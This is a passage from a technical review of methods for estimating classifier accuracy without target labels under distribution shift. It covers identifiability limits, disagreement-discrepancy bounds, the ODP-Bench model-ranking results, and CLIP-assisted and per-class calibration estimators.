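The classifier predicts "deer" for close-ups and "frog" for distant shots. The 25-point gap is the average of the 30-point and 20-point differences between p and p′.

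Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is as hard as identifying the best predictor, the classifier that picks the most probable label for every input. If a method gave the correct accuracy of any classifier, a developer could find the best predictor without labels by changing the predictions for one group of images at a time and keeping each change that raised accuracy. In the example, a developer who already knew the best predictor still couldn't determine its accuracy without labels, because it labels close-ups "frog" and distant shots "deer" under both p and p′ but is 85% accurate under p and 60% accurate under p′.

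The theorem does not rule out a good estimate for a particular classifier. The proof uses a classifier built to expose the difference between p and p′, and for another classifier the differences might cancel out. An assumption about the classifier can therefore replace one about the shift. Average confidence, for example, relies on the classifier being calibrated on the target set.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, found the same limit for prediction sets, which list several plausible labels for an input. The goal was for the sets to include the right label at a chosen rate for every class. They constructed two target distributions with identical inputs but different labels. Any label-free rule that met the goal for both had to return needlessly large sets for one. They also proved that halving the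 error in the cut-offs that determine which labels are included takes about four times as many target labels, the same rate as for estimating accuracy from a random sample.

### Assumptions that make accuracy identifiable

Under covariate shift, source labels reveal the target's P(y|x) for every input that occurs in the source data. The target error is then the average over source examples of

P_target(x)/P_source(x) × (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right).

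An image that is twice as common in the target data counts twice.

Under label shift, the weight is P_target(y)/P_source(y) instead. The target class proportions are unknown, but the user can estimate them by looking for the mix of source classes that would produce the target inputs. Only one mix fits if no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

The two assumptions can give different answers for the same data. Suppose an input records only whether a photograph shows a pond or a meadow, and the source data contain 100 photographs:

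| | Frogs | Deer | Model predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | 45 | 5 | Frog | 90% |
| Meadow | 15 | 35 | Deer | 70% |

The model's source accuracy is 80%. In the target set, 25% of the photographs show ponds. Under covariate shift, the model's accuracy stays at 90% on pond photographs and 70% on the rest, so target accuracy is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 70% = 75%. Under label shift, 75% of frogs and 12.5% of deer still appear at ponds, so the target set must be 20% frogs and 80% deer. The model is right on 75% of frogs and 87.5% of deer, so target accuracy is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 87.5% = 85%. For the same photographs, accuracy therefore falls five points under covariate shift and rises five points under label shift.

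Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions, even if the user knows that one of them holds. (They state that the two answers differ for every classifier, but their proof contains a sign error. The answers can coincide, for instance when the source classes are equally common and the decision boundary lies halfway between them.)

The inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the share of pond photographs in the example must lie between 12.5%, if all the animals are deer, and 75%, if all are frogs. A share of 90% would show that something else had changed. Covariate shift places no such limit on how common each input is, so unlabelled data cannot contradict it. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible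 to identify from unlabelled data.

Natural shifts often mix several changes, and some of them cannot be detected from the inputs. Photographs from a new camera trap show its scenery, but not whether ecologists there label bursts of images differently. *Available Guardrails* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of all requests, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting for the new class shares restored precision to 93.5%, although the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the correct outcomes changed but the requests did not, the inputs contained no information that could be used to fix the error.

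Even if covariate shift holds, reweighting works only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. The fifth hospital in Camelyon17 is probably a problem, because the source data may have few patches stained in similar colours. Garg and colleagues show that reweighting can still work if the user has a function that keeps everything relevant to the label and discards the rest, such as the stain. The source and target data then have to overlap only in what the function keeps. But without target labels, the user can't be sure that it has kept everything relevant.

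*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) uses a broader assumption, called general conditional shift. It proves that the target distribution is identifiable under this assumption if every source class still occurs and no class's distribution of inputs is a weighted combination of the others'. The user still has to decide whether the assumption fits the new data.

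### From an estimate to a bound

A developer who doubts these assumptions may prefer a cautious lower limit on accuracy to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg's *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) calculates such a limit by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on the target set. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement with the model on the target set minus its rate on the source data.

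If the critic were always right, its disagreement with the model would be the model's error, and the discrepancy would be exactly the rise in error from source to target. The true labels are unknown, but nobody chose them to make the model look bad, whereas the critic's training does aim at that. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. If so, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

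target error ≤ source error + discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples used to measure the first two terms. The last term allows for sampling error.

Suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source images and 25% of target images, a discrepancy of 23 points. With 10,000 images in each set and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 36.4% and accuracy is at least 63.6%. With 2,000 images in each set, the sampling term rises to 7.6 points.

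The bound still depends on an assumption about the labels. Suppose the source and target photographs look alike, but ecologists labelled the source photographs individually and the target photographs by burst. A critic cannot disagree with the model more often on one set than on the other, so the discrepancy is about zero. The bound would then limit the target error of the model in the first example to 10% plus the sampling term, although the actual error is 40%. Rosenfeld and Garg exclude this case by assuming that the same labelling rule applies to both datasets.

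They tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including CIFAR-10, FMoW and Camelyon17, with natural and synthetic shifts and several ways of training the model. The critic was a linear classifier that used either the model's hidden-layer features or its logits. These are the results with δ = 0.01, leaving out models trained to make source and target features look alike:

| Method | Accuracy not overstated | Mean absolute error (points) | Average overestimate when too high (points) |
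|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.0% | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| DoC | 16.7% | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| ATC | 28.9% | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| COT | 25.5% | 7.0 | 8.6 |
| Critic, features | 100% | 28.1 | – |
| Critic, logits | 98.9% | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| Critic, logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.9 | 7.7 |

The lower bound from logits was almost always valid but loose. For a model with 80% accuracy, an average gap would give a bound of about 65%. The bound from features would be about 52%, too low to be much use for most decisions. Without the sampling term, the bound is closer to the true accuracy but too high about a quarter of the time.

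The earlier methods overstated accuracy in 71% to 90% of cases, whereas one would expect about half, since they aim for a close estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that the overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. This is partly because an estimate can't exceed 100%, so for a model with 95% accuracy it can be at most 5 points too high. Even so, the estimates are least reliable when accuracy is low, which is when users most need a warning.

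A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a fixed margin from an ordinary estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this with ATC. They chose the margin on all but one dataset so that 95% of the estimates would be safe, then tested it on the remaining dataset. The average error was 15.0 points, the same as for the critic with logits, and 94.4% of the estimates were safe. The other 5.6% were too high by 8.8 points on average.

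The bound from logits held much less often, in only 75% of cases, for models whose training had made source and target features hard to tell apart, as Rosenfeld and Garg expected. The critic's agreement with the model can be used to guess which dataset an image comes from, choosing source if they agree and target if they disagree. If the discrepancy is *D*, this guess is right with probability (1 + *D*)/2 when both datasets are equally common. So if no such guess can be right more than 60% of the time, the discrepancy cannot exceed 20 points, even if the model's error has risen by 40 points.

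With target labels, one can sometimes prove afterwards that the assumption about the critic held. Rosenfeld and Garg proved this for 55.7% of the shifts with at least 500 target examples when the critic used features, and for 25.7% when it used logits. The remaining cases were inconclusive. These checks support the bound's record on past shifts, but they can't show that the assumption will hold on a new shift.

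### Tightening the bound

When source and target data overlap, the critic has to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it on similar target images. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes the critic too pessimistic. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, first trains a classifier to tell source images from target images. It then weights the critic's reward for disagreeing on each target image by the probability that the image comes from the target set. An image equally likely to come from either set gets a weight of 0.5, and one clearly from the target set gets a weight near 1.

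This requires a further assumption, that the model is no more error-prone on target images in the overlapping region than on source images there. Mishra and Liu reran the earlier tests on ten of the image datasets. These are their results for the same kinds of model as in the table above:

| Critic uses | Error, original bound (points) | Error, ODD (points) | Valid, original bound | Valid, ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
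| Features | 28.4 | 25.4 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Logits | 15.3 | 11.9 | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Logits, no sampling term | 10.0 | 9.4 | 68.1% | 49.5% |

With logits, ODD was 3.4 points closer to the true accuracy on average, but 6.6% of its bounds failed at δ = 0.01, when only about 1% should have. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates how much the datasets overlap. The failures were small, overstating accuracy by 2.9 points on average.

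The experiments also included one language task, classifying online comments as toxic or not. The shift was a natural subpopulation shift, since the source comments did not mention Black people and the target comments did. The model's accuracy fell from about 75% to 65%. The original bound gave a lower limit of about 58%, and ODD raised it to about 63%.

Some bounds may be tight only because training failed to find the most damaging critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training losses behind both bounds can favour the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data. The critic should disagree with the model on an image that is somewhat more common in the target data than in the source data. But with ten classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss favours agreement unless the image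 is at least 1.8 times as common in the target data. The measured discrepancy can then be too small, which makes the bound look better than it is.

Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this flaw. In almost 80% of 130 tests, it gave a discrepancy at least as large as the original loss did. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than they should for small values of δ. These tests included models trained to make source and target features look alike, which may account for some of the failures.

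*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead compares the model with every classifier in a chosen group. The model passes if its rate of disagreement with each classifier on the target inputs is at most that classifier's source error plus a small margin. Checking this requires no target labels. If the model passes, its target error is at most the margin plus the source and target errors of any single classifier in the group. This bound is useful if some classifier does well on both datasets, but confirming this requires target labels. If the two sets of camera-trap photographs look alike but ecologists label 30% of them differently, every classifier's source and target errors add up to at least 30 percentage points.

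## Do label-free scores rank models correctly on natural shifts?

Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy. A score that overestimates every model's accuracy by ten points still identifies the best one, which may be all a developer choosing between trained models needs. On natural shifts, the better label-free scores usually get most of the order right, but they rank models poorly on some of the datasets closest to real use, such as photographs from new camera traps.

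The broadest evidence comes from ODP-Bench, for which Yu and colleagues collected 1,444 trained models and tested ten label-free methods on 29 target sets. Of these sets, 22 have natural shifts, four contain synthetic corruptions, and three consist of groups on which models are known to do badly.

The models for each dataset cover different architectures. For example, Yu and colleagues tested the same 109 public models on all the ImageNet sets and the same 57 models (19 architectures with three random seeds each) on all the CIFAR-10 sets. Some datasets have several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. For these, they held out one or two domains at a time, trained 30 models on the rest, and averaged the rank correlations.

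If scores and accuracies follow a bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method, means that the method puts about 75% of pairs of models in the right order. At 0.95 it gets about 90% of pairs right, and at zero it does no better than a coin toss. These are the results for the four strongest methods on 12 of the sets, with the number of effective methods out of all ten:

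| Target set | Shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.790 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic | 0.617 | 0.740 | 0.839 | 0.530 | 2 |
| NICO++ | Natural | 0.970 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 0.929 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Natural | 0.794 | 0.973 | 0.845 | 0.875 | 5 |
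| ImageNet-V2 | Natural | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.845 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Natural | 0.717 | 0.850 | 0.718 | 0.766 | 4 |
| FMoW | Natural | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.955 | 0.299 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Natural | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.540 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Natural | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | −0.513 | 2 |
| TerraInc | Natural | 0.370 | 0.422 | −0.062 | 0.355 | 0 |
| CelebA | Subpopulation | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0.027 | 0 |

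NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object against backgrounds such as grass, rock and water. Nine methods are effective on it, the same number as on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. No method is effective on iWildCam or on TerraInc, a smaller camera-trap dataset with four locations.

A strongly negative correlation is worse than no information. On Camelyon17, a developer who used agreement to choose between two models would pick the worse one nearly three times in four. The developer would at least have had a warning sign in the scattered agreement rates, which neighbourhood invariance doesn't provide.

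### Synthetic corruptions against natural shifts

Yu and colleagues conclude that most current methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Their published averages support this, but one of the ten methods distorts them. Peng and colleagues, who designed MDE, argue that it rises and falls with the model's loss. A low MDE should therefore mean high accuracy, and a working score should have a negative correlation. Yu and colleagues appear to have treated a high MDE as a prediction of high accuracy. MDE's correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 sets and reaches −0.832 on CIFAR-10-C, where the other nine methods all do well. (The correlation of −0.911 on paintings, mentioned earlier as a case where R-squared misleads, probably has the same cause.)

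Leaving MDE out raises the averages for synthetic and natural shifts:

| Target sets | Published average | Average without MDE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 synthetic | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 22 natural | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 3 subpopulation | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Reversing MDE's sign instead of dropping it gives nearly the same results of 0.75, 0.49 and −0.06. So natural shifts are harder on average, but most of the difference comes from the CIFAR datasets. Without MDE, the average correlation is 0.92 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.87 on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 0.70 on ImageNet-C and 0.56 on TinyImageNet-C. The average is higher than ImageNet-C's on NICO++ (0.87), ObjectNet (0.76) and OfficeHome (0.75), a set of household and office objects in four visual styles.

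For the same 57 CIFAR-10 models, the average falls from 0.92 on corrupted images to 0.62 on both CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, 0.54 on STL-10 and 0.49 on CINIC-10, which are all natural shifts. Some of this drop could be noise in the true accuracies, because CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 have only about 2,000 images per version. At 88% accuracy, 2,000 images give a standard error of 0.7 points, which makes it hard to order models of similar accuracy even with every label. But the methods do even worse on STL-10, which has 7,200 images, and CINIC-10, which has 70,000, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason.

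For the ImageNet models, the contrast between natural and corrupted sets nearly disappears. The average is 0.57 over six natural sets and 0.63 over the two corrupted sets. Values on the natural sets range from 0.32 on ImageNet-A to 0.76 on ObjectNet.

Corruption severity probably explains much of the difference between CIFAR and ImageNet. The benchmark's ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C images are all at the highest severity, while the dataset size that Yu and colleagues list for CIFAR-10-C suggests that it includes all five levels. In a separate test, they found that neighbourhood invariance ranked ImageNet models less well as severity increased. The benchmark's results therefore support only the narrower claim that natural shifts are harder than the full range of corruptions for small CIFAR images, and about as hard as the most severe corruptions for ImageNet models.

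### How much do the scores add to source accuracy?

A developer with labelled source data can rank models by source accuracy and ignore the target set. ODP-Bench does not include this method in its comparison, although it can work very well. For the eight ImageNet models discussed earlier, the ranking on the original ImageNet test set had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the ranking on ImageNet-V2.

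The omission matters because three of the four strongest methods use source accuracy. ATC and COTT set their thresholds with it, and agreement-on-the-line, the agreement method that Yu and colleagues used, starts from it. ALine-S, the simpler version of agreement-on-the-line, ranks models exactly as source accuracy does if the line slopes upwards.

These are the average rank correlations for nine methods, without MDE:

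| Method | Uses source accuracy | Synthetic sets | Natural sets | Effective on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COTT | Yes | 0.91 | 0.73 | 18 of 29 |
| ATC | Yes | 0.86 | 0.71 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | Yes | 0.91 | 0.71 | 20 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | No | 0.75 | 0.59 | 15 of 27 |
| COT | No | 0.76 | 0.45 | 7 of 29 |
| Dispersion score | No | 0.62 | 0.42 | 7 of 29 |
| Nuclear norm | No | 0.73 | 0.42 | 7 of 29 |
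| MaNo | No | 0.63 | 0.33 | 4 of 29 |
| DoC | Apparently not | 0.69 | 0.19 | 5 of 29 |

(Neighbourhood invariance has no results for the two text datasets. Yu and colleagues describe their version of DoC as the difference in confidence alone, without source accuracy. If so, it ranks models by how much accuracy they should lose, and a strong model that loses a lot can end up below a weak one that loses little.)

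On ImageNet-V2, ATC, COTT and agreement all have correlations above 0.98, while the nuclear norm has 0.26 and MaNo 0.15. Source accuracy orders models so well on that set that the three high correlations may depend little on the unlabelled target images. The same could be true of ObjectNet. *STAMP* (2026) introduces a method that ranks models using pairs of source images and no target data, and one version reached a correlation of 0.984 on ObjectNet across 27 ImageNet models. The highest correlation for ObjectNet in ODP-Bench is 0.973, for agreement. The two studies used different sets of models, so these figures don't show which method is better, but the *STAMP* result shows that a method can rank models on ObjectNet without using any data from it.

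Label-free scores are more useful where the order of the models changes. ImageNet-A may be such a case, because its creators chose images that one network got wrong. On ImageNet-A, agreement has a correlation of only 0.197, ATC 0.503 and COTT 0.530, while neighbourhood invariance, which does not use source accuracy, reaches 0.818. But neighbourhood invariance has correlations of −0.513 on Camelyon17 and −0.538 on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different laboratory batches. The three methods that use source accuracy all reach about 0.98 on RxRx1. No method does well on all of these sets, and without labels a developer can't be sure which method to trust.

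The number of effective methods also overstates the independent evidence. On the four natural CIFAR-10 sets, the correlations of the nuclear norm, MaNo, the dispersion score and sign-reversed MDE are within 0.03 of each other. On CIFAR-10.2, for example, they are 0.511, 0.511, 0.511 and 0.508. The four scores seem to rank models nearly identically, so an average over the ten methods on these sets largely counts one result four times.

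The training method also affects how well the scores rank models. Yu and colleagues retrained models for PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories, with four techniques meant to make models more robust to shifts. The published average correlation rose from 0.55 to between 0.57 and 0.62. MaNo's correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.79 with one technique and fell to 0.46 with another. A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 between two scores on a single dataset may therefore be due as much to the models as to the scores.

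### Picking the best model

A developer deploying one model cares mainly about the top of the ranking, but rank correlation weights every position equally. Yu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the top tenth of models on two target sets, or the top ten if there were fewer than 100 models.

On ImageNet-A, where most of the 109 models do badly, MaNo had an overall correlation of 0.417. But nine of the 11 models it ranked highest were among the best 11, and its order within that group had a correlation of 0.927. (The main results list 0.209 for MaNo on ImageNet-A, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) A score with a poor overall correlation can therefore still be useful if its errors are among models nobody would choose.

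The reverse happened with ATC on NICO++, with water and outdoor scenes as the target. The overall correlation was 0.952, but it was only 0.455 among the ten models that ATC ranked highest. Eight of these were actually in the top ten, compared with about three expected by chance among 30 models. ATC thus produced a good shortlist but was much less reliable at identifying the best model. Yu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations and don't give the same figures for all 29 sets.

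### Groups on which models do badly

The three subpopulation sets have the worst results. Each has a feature that usually goes with the label in the training data, and the target set contains only images where it doesn't:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Target set | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | 642 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Sex | Blond men | 180 |
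| CheXpert | Ill or not, from a chest X-ray | Race and sex | Women who are ill | 661 |

(Waterbirds is not natural in the sense used here, since its makers combined photographs of birds with new backgrounds.)

Most blond people in the CelebA training data are women, so a model may learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. Yu and colleagues suggest that models then make confident mistakes on blond men, which would distort any score based on confidence. The correlations for ATC are 0.219 on Waterbirds, 0.392 on CelebA and 0.052 on CheXpert. For agreement, they are 0.473, 0.162 and −0.530.

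COT and COTT do far worse, with correlations between −0.786 and −0.960, because both assume that class shares are the same as in the source data, while every image in these target sets has the same correct label. Once a model labels a larger share of the men "blond" than the share of blond people in the source data, each further correct answer moves its predictions away from the source class shares and lowers COT's estimate, so better models get lower scores. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to both methods.

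The seven methods other than COT, COTT and MDE average 0.17 over the three sets. The dispersion score does best, with 0.475, 0.602 and 0.782, but it is mediocre elsewhere.

To find out whether the single class or the misleading feature caused the low correlations, Yu and colleagues split PACS by category and ranked the models on each category separately. All the images in a target set then have the same label, as in CelebA, but no feature points strongly to the wrong class. They used five methods that don't need a mix of classes: ATC, DoC, neighbourhood invariance, MaNo and agreement. The average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the seven categories, with a mean of 0.73. The same methods average 0.72 on the whole of PACS and 0.03 on the three subpopulation sets.

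A single class is therefore not enough to make these five methods fail, which suggests that the misleading feature, or spurious correlation, is the cause. But PACS also differs from the subpopulation sets in that its models choose between seven classes instead of two and its shift is in visual style. Testing the same models on another group from the same dataset, such as waterbirds on water, would be a closer comparison, but Yu and colleagues report results only for the worst groups.

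The individual figures are also imprecise. Each subpopulation set has 30 models, so a score unrelated to accuracy would have a correlation between about −0.37 and 0.37 in 95% of cases. The 30 models come from five training runs for each of six combinations of architecture and starting weights, so they provide less evidence than 30 unrelated models would. The true correlation for ATC on Waterbirds, measured at 0.219, could easily be zero, while COT's −0.960 is too strong to be due to chance.

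### Why earlier papers reported correlations near 1

Papers that introduce label-free scores often report rank correlations above 0.95. Many of them take networks of one architecture and measure how well a score orders different *test sets*. ODP-Bench takes one test set and measures how well the score orders different *models*. A score can be perfect at the first task and useless for the second. In this invented example, the score is average confidence:

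| Target set | Model A accuracy | Model A confidence | Model B accuracy | Model B confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 90% | 85% | 88% | 97% |
| Light fog | 80% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Heavy fog | 60% | 58% | 52% | 80% |

For each model, confidence ranks the three sets correctly, so the rank correlation is 1. But on every set, confidence is higher for model B than for model A, even though A is more accurate. Architectures can differ in how overconfident they are, which affects only comparisons between models.

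Corrupted test sets are especially easy to rank. In the MaNo paper, Xie and colleagues used every corruption at every severity, which gives 95 versions of ImageNet-C for each network. As severity rises, accuracy falls steadily, and so does nearly any other measurement. Averaged over three networks, MaNo's correlation on ImageNet-C was 0.998, but plain average confidence, the simplest method, already had 0.993, so this test can hardly show that a new method is better. In another paper, the same group proposed the gradient score and reported correlations between 0.994 and 0.997 for it on four corrupted datasets.

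The figures for the same methods in ODP-Bench are often very different:

| Target data | Method | One architecture, many test sets (Xie and colleagues) | Many models, one test set at a time (Yu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | MaNo | 0.998 | 0.453 |
| ImageNet-C | ATC | 0.987 | 0.933 |
| PACS | MaNo | 0.946 | 0.489 |
| PACS | ATC | 0.582 | 0.708 |
| OfficeHome | MaNo | 0.913 | 0.754 |
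| OfficeHome | ATC | 0.664 | 0.911 |
| Camelyon17 | ATC | 1.000 | 0.296 |

MaNo ranks test sets better in every case, but ATC ranks models better on PACS and OfficeHome, perhaps because source accuracy helps to tell models apart.

Both papers by Xie and colleagues also report results for "subpopulation shift", with correlations above 0.99 for MaNo. The target images in those tests show new subtypes of familiar classes, but they come from ImageNet-C, so each test set is again a corruption at some severity. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the scores work on a group such as CelebA's blond men.

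The natural shifts in the two papers are a harder test, but they provide few data points. For OfficeHome, Xie and colleagues trained a network on each of the four domains and tested it on the other three, giving 12 pairs. On these, the gradient score averaged 0.923 and MaNo 0.913, while an older method, which measures how well a network predicts the angle by which an image has been rotated, averaged 0.944. With only 12 points, these differences mean little. MaNo's lead on PACS was much larger, 0.946 against 0.501 for average confidence, but it was measured on three similar networks. On two newer architectures, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, MaNo averaged 0.755, below the 0.839 for average confidence.

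Both papers also give the *absolute value* of the rank correlation, so a score that orders the test sets exactly backwards counts as perfect. R-squared, their other measure, ignores direction as well. This matters because the published averages suggest that the direction varies. In the MaNo paper, the dispersion score's correlations on PACS are listed as 0.825, 0.167 and 0.167 for the three networks, with an average of 0.275. That average is correct only if one of the two smaller values was negative. In the gradient paper, the correlations for average entropy on Office-31, a set of office objects from three image sources, are listed as 0.714, 0.828 and 0.714, with an average of 0.276, so one of the 0.714s must have been negative. For that network, a developer who relied on entropy would have expected the highest accuracy on some of the worst test sets.

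The gradient paper's correlations for Camelyon17 are all either 1.000 or 0.500, which suggests that there were only three test sets. Three items have six possible orders, and two of these, the correct order and its reverse, give an absolute correlation of 1. Random scores would therefore get a perfect result a third of the time, so ATC's 1.000 on Camelyon17 is much weaker evidence than its 0.296 across 90 models.

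## How many percentage points off are label-free estimates?

A developer can use a good ranking to choose which model to deploy, but needs an accuracy estimate in percentage points to judge whether that model is accurate enough. The better label-free methods are usually off by 1 to 5 points on average on corrupted images and on re-collected test sets such as ImageNet-V2. The error is often between 5 and 20 points when the target set contains subgroups missing from the training data, and it exceeds 25 points on the worst natural sets. The estimates also tend to be too high.

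### A second opinion from a larger model

Most label-free methods rely on the tested model's own outputs, which are of little help when the model is confidently wrong. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) add a second model trained on far more varied data, a method they call fused reference alignment prediction (FRAP). The second model is usually CLIP, which was trained to match images with text and can score how well an image matches each class name.

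CLIP's raw scores are nearly the same for every class, so FRAP rescales them with a temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities on the target set as close as possible to the tested model's. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, weighting each model by its confidence. To score the image, FRAP multiplies the tested model's probability for each class by the averaged probability and adds up the results. Like ATC, it uses a threshold from the source data to turn the scores into an accuracy estimate.

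Suppose the tested model gives "frog" a probability of 0.8 and "deer" 0.2 on each of two images. On the first image, CLIP gives "frog" 0.7 and "deer" 0.3, so the weights are 0.53 and 0.47, the averaged probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 0.65. On the second, CLIP gives "deer" 0.7, and the score falls to 0.54. With a threshold of 0.6, only the second prediction would count as a mistake, although the tested model is equally confident in both.

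These are average errors in percentage points for two network architectures per dataset, each trained with three random seeds and tested at several stages of training. ATC uses negative entropy here. The last two rows come from BREEDS, which groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and tests models on subgroups that were or were not in the training data.

| Target data | Shift | DoC | ATC | COTT | FRAP with CLIP |
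|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | Natural | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic | 14.2 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test set | None | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Synthetic | 21.4 | 19.6 | 13.7 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 and sketches | Natural | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic | 9.0 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| FMoW | Natural | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.4 |
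| BREEDS, familiar subgroups | Both | 10.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| BREEDS, new subgroups | Both | 20.8 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

FRAP has the lowest average error over the study's 18 groups of target sets, at 6.5 points, just ahead of COTT at 6.7. But that lead is doubtful because of the CIFAR-100 row. The paper lists this set as a natural shift, although it is the ordinary test set. With no shift, DoC and ATC should be almost exactly right, yet both are off by 13 points. Most likely, the labelled source images overlapped with the training images, which would make source accuracy look too high. Without the four CIFAR rows, the average error is 5.2 points for COTT, 6.6 for ATC and 6.9 for FRAP.

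Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones. The average error rose to 8.1 points, but random predictions gave lower errors than CLIP's in 10 of the 18 groups, including FMoW (2.5 points), ImageNet-C (3.0) and the natural ImageNet sets (2.0). CLIP helped only on the CIFAR sets and the new subgroups.

CLIP helps most where it already recognises the target classes. If its predictions are used directly in place of the true labels, the estimate is off by 0.9 to 5.2 points on the four sets of new subgroups, closer than FRAP on all four. On FMoW's satellite images, the same method is off by 41 points. A user would need target labels to find out which case applies, and Li, Zhao and colleagues leave open how to choose the second model.

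### Beyond overall accuracy

A hospital may care less about a model's overall accuracy than about how many melanomas it misses. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) estimates such figures with a tool called MOVAL. Earlier methods correct a model's confidence with one temperature or threshold for all classes. But a model trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident about them and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can be right on average but wrong for every class. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each predicted class. Its final version averages three estimators, which can use different measures of confidence.

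The corrected probabilities also give estimates of *precision*, the share of "melanoma" predictions that are right, and *sensitivity*, the share of melanomas that the model finds. Suppose a model labels three lesions "melanoma" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and labels three others as something else, with melanoma probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The six probabilities add up to 3.2 expected melanomas, 2.4 of them among the first three lesions. Estimated precision is therefore 2.4/3 = 80%, and estimated sensitivity is 2.4/3.2 = 75%.

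Here are the average errors in estimating accuracy and the Dice score, which measures how much the region a model outlines in a scan overlaps with the region an expert outlined. The accuracy rows use ResNets, and the Dice rows use U-Nets, a standard network for outlining regions.

| Task | Measure | Target sets | Raw confidence | ATC | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unbalanced training set | Accuracy | 95 synthetic | 32.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
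| CIFAR-100, unbalanced training set | Accuracy | 95 synthetic | 46.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Skin lesions | Accuracy | 7 natural | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Heart MRI | Dice | 65 synthetic | 17.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Heart MRI | Dice | 4 natural | 15.9 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| Prostate MRI | Dice | 83 synthetic | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Prostate MRI | Dice | 5 natural | 18.9 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, MRI | Dice | 83 synthetic | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
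| Brain lesions, MRI | Dice | 12 natural | 51.8 | 40.5 | 25.5 |

The MRI rows are the fairest comparison of the two kinds of shift, because the task and the source data stay the same. On heart and prostate scans, MOVAL was at least as accurate for other hospitals' scanners as for edited scans. On brain lesions, its error rose from 2.1 points on edited scans to 25.5 on scans from 12 other scanners. Testing it only on edited scans would not have revealed this larger error.

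The published average error for the two 3D tasks, prostate and brain, is 7.7 points. This is the mean of four results, 1.7, 1.6, 2.1 and 25.5, and isn't close to any of them. The 25.5 is itself an average across scanners, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so the error on some scanners must have been well over 30.

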